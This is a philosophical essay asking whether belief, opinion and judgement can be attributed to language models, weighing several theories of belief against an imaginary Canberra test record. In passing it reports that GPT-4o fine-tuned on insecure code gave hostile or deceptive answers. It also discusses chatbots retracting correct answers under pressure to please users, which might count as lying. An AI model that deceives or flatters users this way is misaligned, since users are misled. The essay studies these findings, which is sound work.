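# Whether Words Like Opinion and Belief Can Apply to Language Models

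## What belief, opinion and judgement mean, and which system they are said of

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Users and researchers tend to describe these systems with mental terms such as "know", "think", "believe" and "judge". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the idea that what models believe about the world may shape their output as much as people's beliefs shape theirs. Others reply that these words apply only to humans, and perhaps to some animals, and that applying them to software is a mistake. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates, Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to different authors using the words in different ways.

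In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London imagines telling a colleague that ChatGPT knows her field, "but it thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of". The remark may raise three questions for her. The first is whether ChatGPT will include the unknown paper if somebody asks for a list of her publications, which anyone can find out by asking for one. The second is whether "thinks" is literally true of ChatGPT. A list of publications can't settle this, because the answer depends on what thinking involves. The third is whether the wording misleads. She might take it to mean that ChatGPT has seen the paper somewhere, or that it will give a stranger the same answer tomorrow.

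These questions can have different answers. Shanahan finds the remark natural and easier to say than its technical equivalent about weights and strings of text, but he denies that a simple chatbot has beliefs in the full sense of the word. A listener can use a sentence to predict what a system will do even if the sentence isn't literally true, and a true sentence can still mislead her.

### The three words as said of people

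Philosophers writing in English use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives everyday examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People can believe such things without reflecting on them. This use of the word does not imply doubt, though saying "I believe so" in conversation often does. Beliefs also explain action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Philosophers disagree about whether having a belief consists in having a stored inner representation, a set of dispositions or something else.

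An opinion is a view someone holds on a matter that is contested or depends on values. Merriam-Webster describes an opinion as "a conclusion thought out yet open to dispute", and the American Heritage Dictionary stresses that the holder is confident without having proof. For example, it is an opinion that a city should spend more on buses than on roads. The word can also mean an expert's formal statement or a judge's written reasons, a sense that Merriam-Webster's *Synonyms of opinion* illustrates with doctors and courts. An opinion in this sense is a document, which people can read without asking what its author privately thinks.

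A judgement is the act of reaching a view by weighing considerations, or the view that results. Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2020) describes it as forming an opinion or evaluation "by discerning and comparing". A teacher who compares two essays and decides that one argues better has made a judgement.

Belief, opinion and judgement overlap. Anna reads on a poster that a film lasts three hours, and she believes it without weighing anything. No one disputes the running time. She also thinks the film is too long, which is an opinion, because people who agree about the running time disagree about whether it is excessive. It is also a belief in the philosophers' broad sense, since she takes it to be true. She made a judgement if she reached this opinion by asking which scenes the film could do without, but not if she picked it up from a friend on the way out. Judgements can also concern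 plain fact, as when a carpenter looks at a beam and estimates that it is four metres long.

Dictionaries distinguish these words less firmly. Merriam-Webster's note on synonyms groups opinion, view, belief and conviction together as kinds of judgment that one holds as true, and adds that belief often implies deliberate acceptance, which the coffee mug example lacks. The distinctions are still worth keeping for machines because each word calls for different evidence. A system's consistent answer about a running time is evidence about what it believes. A score out of ten bears on judgement only if something in the system weighed the considerations, which the score alone cannot show.

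### From bare model to chatbot to agent

Underneath every chatbot of this kind is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units and connections between them, each connection with a numerical weight. The network takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", a language model might assign the highest probability to "be" as the next word. Training adjusts the network's weights over millions or billions of examples until its predictions fit the text well. The trained network alone is the bare model, which Shanahan calls "bare-bones". It does nothing until a program supplies it with text.

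Two loops turn the network into a chatbot. The inner loop draws a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. The outer loop lets the user type a message, adds it to the transcript and restarts the inner loop. Only the combined system does something, and so has behaviour to describe. Shanahan notes that people confusingly use "large language model" for both the network and the whole product.

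Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Before releasing a chatbot, developers also post-train the model, first on example exchanges and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. After post-training, the network is no longer a base model, but on its own it is still a bare model, a function from text to probabilities.

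An agent also takes actions other than writing replies, such as retrieving web pages or running code. The surrounding program carries out the action that the model's output specifies and adds the result to the text, so the model's next predictions depend on it. (Textbooks of artificial intelligence use "agent" more loosely, for anything that takes input from an environment and acts on that environment, which includes a plain chatbot.) A chatbot without tools may go on crediting Lind with the unknown paper, but an agent can open her publications page and find that the title isn't there.

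Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a system cannot reason or believe because it only predicts tokens. The inference leaves out post-training, which optimises the network for something besides prediction, and it wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. Their objection shows only that describing a model's training does not settle whether it has beliefs.

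### Instances and personas

ChatGPT holds many conversations at once, and what it writes in one may contradict what it writes in another. This has led philosophers to ask which entity, if any, a belief would belong to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the main candidates. Several writers consider the model itself a poor candidate, because its weights do not change during a conversation and its behaviour varies greatly with context. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip serves several conversations in parallel. Many therefore prefer the instance, meaning the model together with the particular text it is working from, whichever machines do the computing.

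Even for a single instance, it can be unclear where it begins and ends, because some products switch models in the middle of a conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the New York University philosopher David Chalmers holds that users are talking to something tied to the thread of the conversation, which would survive the switch. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how models process text. A model stores numerical records for each token in a conversation and draws on them in later steps. A different model cannot use those records and has to build its own from the transcript. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found internal activity representing "rabbit" before Claude began the line. If another model had taken over after the line's first two words, "His hunger", it would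 have received those words but not the plan, and might well have ended the line with "habit". Whether "it still thinks what it thought a minute ago" is true after a switch therefore depends on which entity "it" refers to.

A persona is a character that a model presents, such as the helpful assistant. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* describes an account on which pretraining teaches a model a range of characters and post-training selects and refines the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word for characters that are stable enough to recognise again and have broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, so a role that a user invents for one evening may not qualify. As evidence that some personas are this stable, they cite, among other things, an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers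 to half of the evaluation questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin also cite early findings that the internal signal marking a claim as true or false changes with the persona. If that holds up, a researcher who reads the signal may learn what the assistant character takes to be true, which may differ from what the model would treat as true under another character.

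The sentence "It thinks Lind wrote the paper" can therefore be about several things. The table below lists what would have to be true in each case, with "thinks" used loosely to mean a steady tendency to treat something as true.

| What "it" refers to | What would make the sentence true |
|---|---|
| Bare model | Across many different opening texts, the network gives high probability to continuations that credit Lind with the paper |
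| Chatbot | The product credits her with it in most conversations where the matter comes up |
| Agent | The system relies on her authorship when it acts, for example by adding the paper to a bibliography under her name |
| Instance | The replies in this one conversation treat her as the author, perhaps only because the user said so at the start |
| Persona | The character treats her as the author wherever the model presents that character |

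If a user types at the start of a chat that Lind wrote the paper, the sentence "it believes that Lind wrote the paper" may be true of that instance but of nothing else in the table. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. Anyone who reports a model's belief has to say which of these they tested.

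### Literal, extended, metaphorical and stipulated use

The meaning of the verb needs as much care as the choice of its subject. Carrie Figdor's post *The Problem*, which introduces her book *Pieces of Mind*, lists psychological verbs from peer-reviewed biology, where plants and fruit flies are said to make decisions, neurons to have preferences, and bacteria to converse. She asks how to interpret these verbs, and the same choice of interpretations arises for language models.

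A speaker uses a word literally when they mean that the word, in its standard sense, is true of the thing. In an extended use, the speaker seriously applies the word to new kinds of things because they share something with the old ones. Computer "memory" is an example, and a technician can check a customer's complaint that a laptop has too little of it. An extended word may or may not still refer to what it referred to before. Figdor thinks that the verbs biologists apply to plants and neurons do, and that human decisions are one special case of deciding. The rival view she takes most seriously is that these verbs are true of plants and neurons but now refer to something different.

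A speaker who uses a metaphor does not mean that the word is true of the thing. Someone who complains that the lift hates the fourth floor will not defend the claim if a neighbour objects that lifts have no feelings. A stipulation is a decision to use a word in a certain way, as when a contract defines "day" as a working day. It can be convenient or confusing, but it cannot be false. Chalmers's "quasi-belief" is a stipulated term. Stipulation may also play a part where a word's ordinary meaning does not settle whether it applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Dretske thought the dispute over how complex a creature's inner representations must be to count as beliefs was about terminology.

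*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) contains a rule for deciding when a chatbot has claimed or implied that it is sentient. "I feel emotions" counts, but "I do not know the answer" does not, because the rule excludes mental terms used merely as metaphors or technical terms. That is sensible for counting claims of sentience, but it groups two different uses together. A few test questions can show that the chatbot's sentence is false if "know" is a technical term here, but not if it is a metaphor.

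The wording alone seldom shows which use a speaker intends. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that a person who says "ChatGPT is conscious" might have, and he expects much of his analysis to apply to other human traits that people attribute to AI. The company that makes the companion chatbot Replika markets it as a friend that "cares" but states on another page that it is not sentient, which Peters classes as strategic pretence. A user might say that Replika cares as part of a game of imagination. Another might accept the claim as a working assumption without believing it, much as scientists still calculate with Newton's mechanics, and a third might believe it.

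Two of Lind's colleagues could agree on every answer ChatGPT will give about her paper and still disagree about whether it thinks she wrote it. If one uses "thinks" in an extended sense and the other uses it in the sense that applies to people, they have what philosophers call a verbal dispute, which disappears once they explain what they mean. If both use it in the sense that applies to people, they still disagree, and to make progress they need an account of what it takes to believe something.

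## One sentence about a model, tested against seven definitions of belief

Philosophers have several accounts of belief, and these differ over which observations matter. They are easier to compare using a simple fact, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Many people guess Sydney, so a system can easily get this wrong, and anyone can look up the answer.

Suppose that researchers want to know whether the sentence "this model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true of a certain chatbot. They test it in several hundred separate conversations and examine its internal activity. The chatbot is imaginary, and so are these results:

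- When users asked for the capital, it answered correctly in 98 of 100 conversations.
- When users asked for a travel plan that depended on the answer, such as a trip to see the national parliament, it chose Canberra in 90 of 100 conversations.
- When users insisted, without giving a reason, that the capital was Sydney, it withdrew its correct answer in 30 of 100 conversations.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity, classed "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true.
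- The researchers found no sign of experience that all of them accepted.

The table applies seven definitions of belief to this record. Most of them have rival versions, and the wording here is a simple one.

| Definition | Results that count | Irrelevant results | Verdict on this record | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human by stipulation: only a human being can believe anything | None | All five | No | Only a different definition |
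| Consciousness: only a being that has experiences can believe anything | The search for signs of experience | The other four, unless a theory links them to experience | Undecided | A test for experience that researchers accept |
| Dispositionalism: to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in the ways typical of that belief | Answers, travel plans and retractions | The probe; also experience, if the version leaves out feelings | Largely yes | Travel plans that usually ignored the fact |
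| Interpretationism: to believe something is to behave in ways well predicted by treating one as a rational believer | Answers, travel plans and retractions, read together with the system's apparent goals | The probe and experience | Probably yes | Another explanation that predicted the behaviour better |
| Representationalism: to believe something is to have an inner state that stands for it and guides what one does | The probe; behaviour, as a sign that the system uses the state | Experience | Undecided | An experiment that altered the state and recorded what the chatbot then did |
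| Norms: to believe something is to be in a state that is defective if it is false or goes against the evidence | The retractions, but only alongside facts about training | Experience, and the probe taken alone | Undecided | Details of the training; a comparison of evidence with mere pressure |
| Shared practice: to believe something is to take a position that one can defend and correct with others, about a world that all can check | Mainly the retractions | The probe and experience | Not shown | Conversations in which the system checked a source and corrected the user or itself |

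Researchers who agree on all five results can still disagree about the sentence. Millière and Buckner argue that in the wider debate over language models, too, researchers' background assumptions, often unstated, determine which evidence they treat as relevant.

### Being human and being conscious

If only human beings can believe things, the researchers' tests were unnecessary, because a chatbot would not believe that Canberra is the capital whether it always chose Canberra or always chose Sydney. The definition also does not explain what a human being needs in order to believe this, so anyone who adopts it needs a second definition for people. They can then ask whether the chatbot would meet the second definition if being human were not required.

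The consciousness requirement can't plausibly demand a conscious thought for every belief, since people go on believing that Canberra is the capital while they are asleep. A more plausible version requires only that a believer be capable of having experiences. The record doesn't settle whether the chatbot is, because the researchers found no sign of experience that all of them accepted, and they have no test that all of them accept. Someone who was sure before reading the results that software has no experiences will say that the chatbot believes nothing, and someone who was unsure will leave the question open. Schwitzgebel's term belief* is meant for people who don't want to wait until the question about consciousness is answered.

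### Dispositions to behave

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes dispositionalism as the view that an agent believes something if it is disposed to behave as if that were true.

On this view, the travel plans are better evidence of belief than the direct answers. A pupil may memorise "Canberra" for a geography test and then, on a family holiday, look for the parliament in Sydney. She has learned to answer one question, but she lacks most of the other tendencies of someone who believes Canberra is the capital. The chatbot chose Canberra in 90 of 100 plans, so the fact affected what it did when nobody asked about it. If that number fell to 10 while the direct answers stayed at 98, a dispositionalist would have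 good reason to compare the chatbot to the pupil.

The 30 retractions are harder to assess. A dinner guest might give in to an insistent host out of politeness without changing her belief. A guest who gave in at 30 dinners out of 100 would seem less sure of herself. Dispositionalism sets no exact limit on how many lapses a believer may have, and "it believes this, but not firmly" seems a fair description of the record. Schwitzgebel's version also includes typical feelings, such as surprise on reading that the capital is Sydney.

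### The intentional stance

Interpretationists also look at behaviour, but they ask what would explain it. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then looking for a good move. This is much easier than tracing the current in its circuits or studying its program. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. On his view, a system has beliefs if this method predicts its behaviour well.

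Applying the method to the chatbot means assuming that it wants to help its users and has learned from a lot of text, most of which names Canberra as the capital. A rational agent in that position would tell someone who wants to visit the parliament to go to Canberra. The prediction that the chatbot will do the same is right 90 times out of 100, and we can make it without knowing the network's weights.

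Wilder points out in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that predictability alone is not enough. A pendulum is very predictable, but crediting it with beliefs doesn't help anyone predict it better. Wilder adds that attributing sufficiently strange beliefs and desires can make sense of any behaviour. The chatbot's correct answers would also fit the hypothesis that it believes the capital is Sydney and wants to mislead everyone who asks. To exclude that hypothesis, the interpreter needs some standard for what a rational agent with the chatbot's information ought to believe. Wilder accepts that people never fully meet such standards either, but thinks the description becomes useless without one.

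Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman deny that this makes beliefs a convenient fiction. They call their version objective interpretationism and compare beliefs with tectonic plates, which are real if the best geological theory includes them. It does, because they help explain what geologists observe. In psychology the data are behaviour, so on this view a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they are part of the best theory of its behaviour. It can have them even if no one has taken the intentional stance towards it, just as the plates existed before geologists thought of them.

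Because an interpreter attributes beliefs and desires together, the meaning of the 30 retractions depends on which desires the interpreter attributes to the chatbot. Saying "Sydney" under pressure counts against its believing that the capital is Canberra if it aims to give correct information, but may be what a system with that belief would do if it aims to please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that outputs that look unstable may come from a stable goal such as pleasing the user, and would then be evidence of lying rather than of missing beliefs. They also suggest replying that each conversation contains a separate agent with its own beliefs. The sentence about Canberra would then stay true of the instances in 70 conversations and might stop being true of those in the other 30.

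A follow-up question could help distinguish these explanations. After the chatbot concedes that the capital is Sydney, the user could ask which airport is nearest to the national parliament. If the chatbot names Canberra's, it probably changed only its wording when it conceded. If it names Sydney's, the result is harder to interpret, because a desire to please could also explain that answer. An interpreter who explains every wrong answer as politeness has stopped predicting anything, which is the danger Wilder describes.

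### Inner states, and a divided verdict

For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, the chatbot has to contain a state that represents Canberra as the capital and plays the right part in producing its answers and plans. Predicting its behaviour isn't enough, so they would be interested in the probe.

A successful probe shows that a model's activity carries information about a feature, but not that the model uses that information. Millière and Buckner treat these as separate conditions on representation. A pattern of activity meets the information condition if researchers can reliably read the feature from it, and the use condition if changing the pattern changes the model's behaviour in a corresponding way. Their example is grammatical number. Researchers train a probe to read from a model's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then remove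 that information while leaving the rest intact. If the model now writes verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it had been using the information.

Nobody has done the equivalent for Canberra. The test would involve altering the pattern until the probe classified the sentence as false, then asking the chatbot for more travel plans. If the chatbot still sent people to Canberra, the probe would have detected something that the chatbot represents but does not use. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes use as one of four criteria for belief-like states, along with accuracy, coherence and uniformity.

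Goldstein and Levinstein apply both approaches to real systems and reach mixed conclusions. They are confident that language models have internal representations, and argue that the models meet five conditions for representation from the philosophical literature. The internal states should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and come from some process of selection.

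Part of Millière and Buckner's evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules or description of the board. Probes could still read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner also cite an experiment in which researchers altered the model's internal record of a square, and its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. This shows that the model uses the record to choose moves, which goes well beyond what the Canberra probe shows. But Othello is a small, closed world with fixed rules, and later work suggests that the model relies on many separate and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb. Whether ordinary language models make similar use of an internal representation of the real world is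 more controversial.

Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. They think a chatbot's being limited to writing text is no objection, since a person who could act only through text might still have beliefs and desires. They also see signs of planning. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as responder if it had already played the proposer. Coding agents show more planning, since they break a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and change the plan when something fails.

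Against this, they point out that an agent gets its goals from the user's prompt and begins each session with no memory of the last. (The second point does not hold for products that store notes between conversations.) They also cite Millière's argument that post-training produces shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal.

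They expect representationalists to have an easier time than interpretationists, since researchers can inspect everything inside a model but have less behavioural evidence than they have for people. Instability is a problem for representationalists too. A state that stands for Canberra being the capital may not be a belief if it guides the chatbot in one conversation and has no effect in the next. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, offer representationalists some encouragement. They found that altering a model's activity along the directions their probes had identified reliably changed its later behaviour, though the states they found were only moderately coherent. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers should begin inside the model. They consider the methods for matching inner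 states to beliefs too fragile, and want to ground such research in behaviour. Under both approaches, the next step with the Canberra record is to change the inner state and observe the travel plans.

### Norms of truth and evidence

Some philosophers define belief by the standard that applies to it. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the idea that this standard, or norm, is truth with the example of someone who is not head chef at a French restaurant. She makes no mistake by imagining that she is, but if she believes it, there is something wrong with her belief, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. They also warn against counting every store of information as knowledge, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

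They use this norm to argue that a model fresh from pretraining has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. During pretraining, an internal state works as it should if it helps the model predict the training text. If most of the text had named Sydney as the capital, a state that represented Sydney as the capital would be false but not defective, because it would help the model predict the text. The same is true if the model builds an elaborate internal picture of the world, because a simple, inaccurate picture might predict the text best. Since falsehood alone is never a defect in these states, none of them is a belief.

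Hofweber and colleagues do not think the argument extends to all chatbots. If the people who rate responses during post-training reward truthfulness, the process selects internal states partly for helping produce truthful answers. Truth then becomes part of the standard for those states, so they can be beliefs.

This last step is open to doubt. Raters reward what they take to be true, so a rater who thought the capital was Sydney would reward the wrong answer. Raters may also reward agreeable answers. It is therefore unclear whether training holds a state to the standard of truth or of winning approval. Thirty retractions in response to insistence alone are roughly what one would expect from a system that had learned to win approval, although the record does not show how the chatbot came to behave this way.

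Even if the norms apply, a system may fail to meet them. Hofweber and colleagues call a system arational if norms of rationality do not apply to it, as with a toaster, and irrational if they apply and it falls short, as with a person whose beliefs contradict each other. They are mainly concerned with norms of coherence. A rational believer does not believe both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Strength of belief has to be coherent too. For degrees of belief between 0 and 1, this requires:

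P(Canberra is the capital) + P(Canberra is not the capital) = 1

"Are Language Models Rational?" proposes a way to work out a model's degrees of belief from its next-token probabilities, and concludes that coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. Millière and Buckner report an objection by Keeling and Street, who argue that nobody has a satisfactory way to derive degrees of belief in claims from token probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "The" a probability of 0.3. Some replies that begin with "The" will continue "capital is Canberra", so the model's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital is not simply 0.6.

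Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, draws a more negative conclusion from the norms of belief. She divides theories of belief into three groups. According to the first, belief has no norm. According to the second, which she calls "mere constitutivist", it has one only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and according to the third, normativism, it has one in a stronger sense. Mere constitutivists regard the norm of truth as part of what the word "belief" picks out, roughly as moving diagonally is part of what a bishop is in chess, which doesn't mean that anyone ought to play chess. Normativists think that believers really ought to believe what is true. Hernandez Flowerman argues that if either of these last two kinds of theory is correct, language models cannot have beliefs because of how the models are structured.

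Her argument assumes that belief has norms, which Papineau (2013) denies in *There Are No Norms of Belief*. He accepts that there is valid advice about what to believe, but traces it to more general considerations, such as moral or personal value. On such a view, a traveller should get the capital right because she wants to reach the parliament, and believing adds no further rule. Hofweber and colleagues cannot reject the argument on this ground, since they rely on the norm of truth themselves. They disagree with Hernandez Flowerman about chatbots because they think later training can supply what pretraining leaves out. The main question is whether being selected for truthfulness is enough to place a state under the norm, or whether the system must also be able to treat the norm as a reason.

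As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, the philosopher Grace Helton argues that someone who has a belief is obliged to change it when she meets strong evidence against it, and that nobody is obliged to do what she can't. On this view, a system that cannot change its state in response to evidence has no beliefs. This seems to exclude chatbots, whose weights stay fixed while people use them. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still learn from the text of a conversation. GPT-3, for example, often did better at naming a person's nationality after seeing a few worked examples. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, because such changes last only as long as the conversation, Helton's argument may allow models to have only passing beliefs.

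The retraction test does not distinguish responding to evidence from giving in to pressure. The researchers could repeat it with a second group of users who, instead of insisting, supply what looks like the text of a new law moving the capital to Melbourne. A system that changed its answer when shown the law, but not when users merely insisted, would be responding as a believer should. If it changed its answer equally often in both cases, there would be little reason to say that it responds to evidence.

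### Checking a shared world

The seventh definition concerns what happens between speakers. Someone who states that Canberra is the capital invites others to challenge her, and she can show them a map or admit that she was wrong. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) is about how words get their meaning, but it contains the main idea behind this definition, a distinction between taking part in norms and merely picking up regularities. Suppose two people look at an animal, and one calls it a tiger while the other thinks it is a leopard. The second can explain that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. The first can look again, question whether the rule applies here, or ask who made it a rule. A program that has only learned to produce the usual caption for a picture does none of this.

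If having a belief means being able to take part in such exchanges, the probe is irrelevant. The 98 correct answers could come from having picked up a regularity. The conversations in which the user disagreed are the most relevant, but they provide little evidence. In 30 the chatbot gave in though the user offered no reason, and in 70 it kept its answer, which a recorded message could also do. The evidence would be stronger if the chatbot asked the user where she had read that the capital was Sydney, or opened the parliament's website and quoted the address. An agent that can retrieve pages is better able to do this than a chatbot without tools. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, also connects belief in the full sense with a world that speakers share.

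This definition would be too strict if it required every believer to argue. Infants and dogs don't discuss the rules for telling tigers from leopards, yet many people credit them with beliefs. A defender of the definition can answer that infants and animals believe in a weaker sense, but then the chatbot may also believe in a weaker sense.

### "By definition, machines have no beliefs"

Some people would reject this exercise because they hold that machines have no beliefs by definition. If this is a stipulation, it settles how they will use the word but adds no knowledge about the machine. When the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto, Pluto's mass and orbit stayed the same, and astronomers gained no information for predicting its position. Similarly, nobody can work out from a definition whether the chatbot will send the next visitor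 to Canberra.

A stipulation can still be useful. An editor might reserve "believes" for people so that readers never wonder whether a program has feelings. But that stipulation does not support conclusions about how a program behaves. Someone might argue that machines have no beliefs, so it makes no difference what this chatbot treats as true when it books flights. The premise is true by definition, but the conclusion does not follow, because it depends on how the chatbot behaves. In the record, the chatbot's treatment of the fact affected 90 travel plans.

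Those who say "by definition" often have a better reply. They may deny that they are stipulating anything and claim that the ordinary word "belief" already applies only to humans, much as "bachelor" applies only to unmarried men. On this view, someone who says that a chatbot believes something has misunderstood the word, like someone who describes a married bachelor. Millière and Buckner describe a similar position as the default sceptical view, on which attributing beliefs to a language model is a category error that comes from anthropomorphism.

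Unlike a stipulation, this claim about usage may be false. If being human were part of the meaning of "believe", then "The dog believes that the ball is under the sofa" should sound as contradictory to a competent speaker of English as "a married bachelor". It doesn't, and neither does a story in which a visitor from another planet believes that the Earth is uninhabited. This is some evidence that being human is not part of the word's meaning. A defender could say instead that the word applies only to living things, or only to beings with experiences, since people who enjoy the story probably imagine that the visitor has them. That is a more plausible account of the word, but it is no longer the claim that only humans believe, and it needs support from how people speak about things that are neither alive nor conscious.

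### Banning the word

In a 2011 paper on verbal disputes, Chalmers proposed a test that can help show whether two people disagree about the chatbot or only about the word. They stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, they have a real disagreement and a clearer statement of it. Otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.

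Suppose Priya thinks the chatbot believes that Canberra is the capital, and Daniel thinks it doesn't. They agree to stop using "believe", "think" and "know". Daniel may turn out to accept all five results and expect the same future answers, plans and retractions as Priya, having objected only because he reserves "believe" for people. In that case, they have no disagreement left about the chatbot.

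Daniel might instead say that the travel plans succeeded because the training text is full of trips to the Australian parliament, and predict that the chatbot will fail on an unusual request, such as where to send a parcel for the prime minister's office. Priya expects it to get about 90 of 100 such requests right too. They could settle that disagreement with a morning's testing. Or he might say that the chatbot has no experiences, while she is unsure whether it does. That disagreement would also remain under the ban, though nobody knows how to settle it.

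The test requires more than replacing "belief" with a more modest word. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) is an imagined exchange in which a speaker offers to call a model's beliefs "subjective distributions", then a "probability distribution", then a "belief-like representation". The audience objects to each. Some of the objections are about the model. One person says the numbers may not act like real probabilities, which can be checked, and the speaker answers that the probabilities people give often don't either. The objection to "subjective" is about experience. The speaker keeps looking for an acceptable label instead of asking the audience what they expect the model to do, or to lack, that would make the label wrong.

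Chalmers recognises that the test has limits. Some words, perhaps including "conscious", may be so basic that the parties can't state their disagreement without them. If Priya and Daniel had to give up "conscious", "experience" and "feeling", they might find nothing left to disagree about, even though their disagreement was real. Failing to find a sentence they disagree on is therefore weaker evidence that a dispute is only verbal when the banned words are hard to explain in other terms.

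Chalmers also describes a method that keeps the word but gives each party's meaning its own label. Priya can then say that the chatbot has belief-by-disposition, Daniel can say that it lacks human-belief, and both may be right. Arguing about which of the two is really belief would not help either of them predict what the chatbot will do. The choice could still matter if something else depended on the word. For example, if an airline's terms promised a refund whenever its booking system "believed" a false fare, Priya and Daniel would have a reason to care which meaning a court adopted.

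## How ordinary speech came to say that animals, companies and machines believe things

English speakers said that dogs, companies and heating systems believe things long before anyone could chat with a program. People who claim that the ordinary word "belief" covers only humans, or only beings with experiences, have to explain this usage. They can call it metaphor, or shorthand for something about people. Philosophers have debated whether either explanation is right in each case.

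### A dog at the wrong tree

In the early 1970s the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs at an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, puts its paws on the oak and barks up into the branches. Most people watching would say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. This explains why it is barking at an empty tree, while the cat's actual location does not.

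As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* explains, Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from entertaining the thought. He held that a dog can think that the cat is in the oak without entertaining that thought, so the words "the cat is in the oak" need not pass through its mind. People, too, believe many things without reflecting on them.

Donald Davidson replied in 1982 that the dog has no beliefs, because nothing without language has any. Part of his argument was that a dog's behaviour could never settle which belief to attribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) gives several possibilities, such as that the cat went up the oldest tree in the yard, the best-smelling tree, or the one it climbed last time. A person could hold one of these beliefs without the others, and we could ask her which she held. Davidson also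 thought that nobody can believe that something is a tree without believing much else about trees, such as that they grow and have roots, and that only speech could give us grounds for attributing all these beliefs.

Few philosophers have been persuaded. The problem of description also arises with people, and David Armstrong argued that it does not affect what we ordinarily mean. On his view, someone who says that the dog thinks the cat is up the tree identifies the situation the belief is about but leaves open how the dog conceives of it. The dog may think of the cat as something to chase. Experiments can narrow down the possible ways the dog conceives of the situation by changing one feature at a time, such as the smell of the tree. Some critics also object that if sharing a belief about trees required sharing many other beliefs about them, a botanist and a child could hardly ever agree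 that something is a tree.

In ordinary speech, people attribute only some kinds of belief to animals. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university notes, connects Davidson's view with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow. The philosopher John Searle likewise thought that animals cannot think about days of the week, because that requires a system of symbols. People who happily say that a dog thinks its owner is at the door would hesitate to say that it thinks he will be back on Thursday. They seem to attribute to the dog only the beliefs it can show by its behaviour, rather than denying it all beliefs or allowing it every belief a person could have.

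### Davidson's argument from error

Davidson's main argument was that a creature must have the concept of belief to have beliefs, and must have language to have that concept. He supported the first claim with the example of surprise. Suppose a woman believes there is a coin in her pocket, reaches in and finds nothing. Davidson took her surprise to involve recognising that her belief was false, which requires the idea that a belief can be wrong about a world that doesn't depend on it. For the second claim, he held that a creature gets this idea only by comparing its own view with another's, which he thought required language.

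Peter Carruthers gives a simpler account of surprise. The woman needs only a mechanism that detects a conflict between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". When it does, her eyes widen and her attention moves to the pocket. Both contents are about the coin, not her beliefs, so she could be surprised without having the concept of belief.

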